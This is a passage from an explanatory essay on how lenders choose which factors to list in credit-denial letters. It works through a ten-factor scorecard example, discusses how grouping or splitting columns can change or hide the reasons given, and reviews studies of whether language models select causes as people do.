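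0.87 × 0.5 / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

The calculation works only if Ben chooses as other people do. Suppose a lender's software always names the rarer factor, whichever rule the lender uses. Both 0.87 and 0.33 then become 1, and the answer is 0.5. An applicant who takes "short credit history" as a sign of the both-rule may be almost three-quarters sure that the lender uses it, although the letter gives no evidence about which rule the lender uses.

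The applicant may also draw conclusions from what the letter leaves out. Participants knew that Ben had to pick one of two causes and that both had occurred, but she usually doesn't know how many factors counted against her or why the list stops. If the letter gives four reasons, she could reasonably assume that the rest of her file was fine.

### Cutting a list of ten

Suppose an applicant loses 100 points across ten factors on a lender's scorecard. Each factor's share is the portion of those points lost on it.

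| Factor | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Length of credit history | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Where she shops | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Recent inquiries | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Time at address | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Income | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Time in job | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Size of loan | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Number of accounts | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Bank references | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The first four factors account for 55% of the points she lost, so a four-reason letter leaves out almost half of the explanation. If the lender approves anyone who loses 40 points or fewer, she could fix all four problems and still miss the cutoff by 5 points. She would get the loan if she also fixed her time at address.

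That factor isn't in the letter because it tied with recent inquiries and came after it in the lender's database. The lender could avoid an arbitrary choice by printing both, which the guidance allows. It could also stop at three, but then the letter would cover less than half of the lost points. After the third factor, the shares fall by at most 0.01 at a time, so there is no obvious place to stop.

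Small differences like these also make the fourth place unstable. If the lender retrained its model and income rose by two points while the others stayed the same, income would take the last place on the list. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) shows how cutting a list can expose such changes. It ranks twelve inputs to models that predict students' answers, and compares the rankings from models trained on different parts of the data. On one dataset, the full rankings were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.993, and the top three inputs always matched. But the overlap between the top fives was only 0.844, where 1 means identical lists. These rankings describe whole models, and the order for a single person could be less stable.

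Grouping related factors changes the list too. Time at address and time in job could become "stability of residence and employment", with a share of 0.18. That would tie for first place, and the top four would then cover 63% of the points. Recent inquiries would drop out. The lender could go further and sort all ten factors under four headings, which would cover everything, but a heading such as "credit history" wouldn't tell the applicant what to fix. (Near-duplicate columns are a stronger case for grouping, since they record the same fact.)

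A lender can use the same freedom to hide a factor. If it didn't want to admit that it looks at where people shop, it could split that column into two types of shop worth 0.06 each, and neither would come close to the top four. The letter would then list card balances, credit history, inquiries and time at address, which together cover 53% of the points instead of 55%. The split would remove the tie without changing any decision, and every reason listed would be true.

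The rule against leaving out a principal reason should prevent this, but it is hard to apply when the lender's own columns determine which factors look principal. It would help if the lender fixed the groups, the tie-breaking rule and the stopping point before any applications arrived, and kept a record of them. An auditor could then check whether the lender had changed the columns just before an awkward factor dropped off the list of reasons.

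### Letting a language model choose

A person or program also has to turn the scores into sentences. Rossberg and colleagues used a fixed template that states the prediction, lists the inputs that pushed toward it in order of importance, and then adds any that pushed the other way as a caveat. It describes numbers as above or below average. The resulting text is dull, but the template can't silently omit an input.

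*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a system in which an attribution method scores the inputs to a model of student performance. A language model then selects what to mention, following a theory of explanation from social science, and the student gets a short, practical version. This could produce much better explanations than a template, but it adds a second round of selection after the scoring.

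It isn't clear that a language model would select causes as people do. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MoCa* with 144 stories from psychology experiments. They asked 25 people whether a given factor caused the outcome, and used the answers to class each story as yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-4, the best model at the time, matched the human answer for 43.1% of the stories. Answering "no" every time would have matched about 35%. Factors such as whether someone had broken a norm also affected the models' answers differently than people's. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

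More recently, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models the psychology directly in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*. The models first decided whether a factor was necessary, sufficient, intended or contrary to a norm, and a fixed procedure then combined the answers into a verdict. This consistently brought the models closer to human judgments on a test with 1,093 items. However, 930 of the items are stories that GPT-4o rewrote from the others, and they keep the original answers. Nobody ran new experiments to confirm that people would judge the rewritten stories the same way.

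Another option may be to ask a model directly. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to distinguish a technically necessary factor from one that an ordinary person would single out as the cause.

A model may also write about causes that aren't there. Carro and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the data didn't support any causal link. Every model systematically inferred one anyway. A model given a list of attribution scores might similarly write that short credit histories cause people to default, when the scores show only that the lender's model took off points for them.

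A language model that selected causes exactly as people do would still be risky to use for denial letters. Under the both-rule, it would tend to name the short history and omit the high balances, though the denial depended equally on both, so the lender would have left out a principal reason. It is safer for the lender to choose the reasons by a fixed rule, use the language model only to word them, and check that the finished letter includes all of those reasons and no others.

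### Full rankings on request

A lender could avoid most of these problems by sending the whole ranking, but many people would struggle to read it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations for their use under European data protection law. Their comments on SHAP plots for single decisions ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me", and two experts thought the plots might mislead people. One expert still saw a use for the plots, because customers would know where to inquire further and could contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation.

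The lower part of a ranking can also reveal mistakes. In *Explainability for Embedding AI*, Weber (2025) designed a test of error detection by swapping two labels in housing data: "longitude", one of the most important inputs, and "number of households", one of the least. After the swap, latitude still ranked high, but the input labelled "longitude" hardly mattered, which makes no sense for a location. Someone who saw only the first few inputs could easily miss this. In the lending example, an applicant might notice from the ninth entry that her file contains a stranger's accounts.

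A full ranking can make a one-point difference look meaningful, and the order still depends on the baseline and the columns. It may also make the short list less satisfying. In the first experiment on plural causes, participants rated single causes lower when they had already rated the pairs, perhaps because the pairs made the single causes look incomplete.

The best compromise is probably a short letter, with the full ranking available to anyone who asks. Many applicants won't ask, so the letter should make clear how much it leaves out. For the applicant with ten factors, the lender could write: "These four factors account for 55 of the 100 points you lost. Six others account for the rest." She would then have no reason to assume that everything else in her file was fine.
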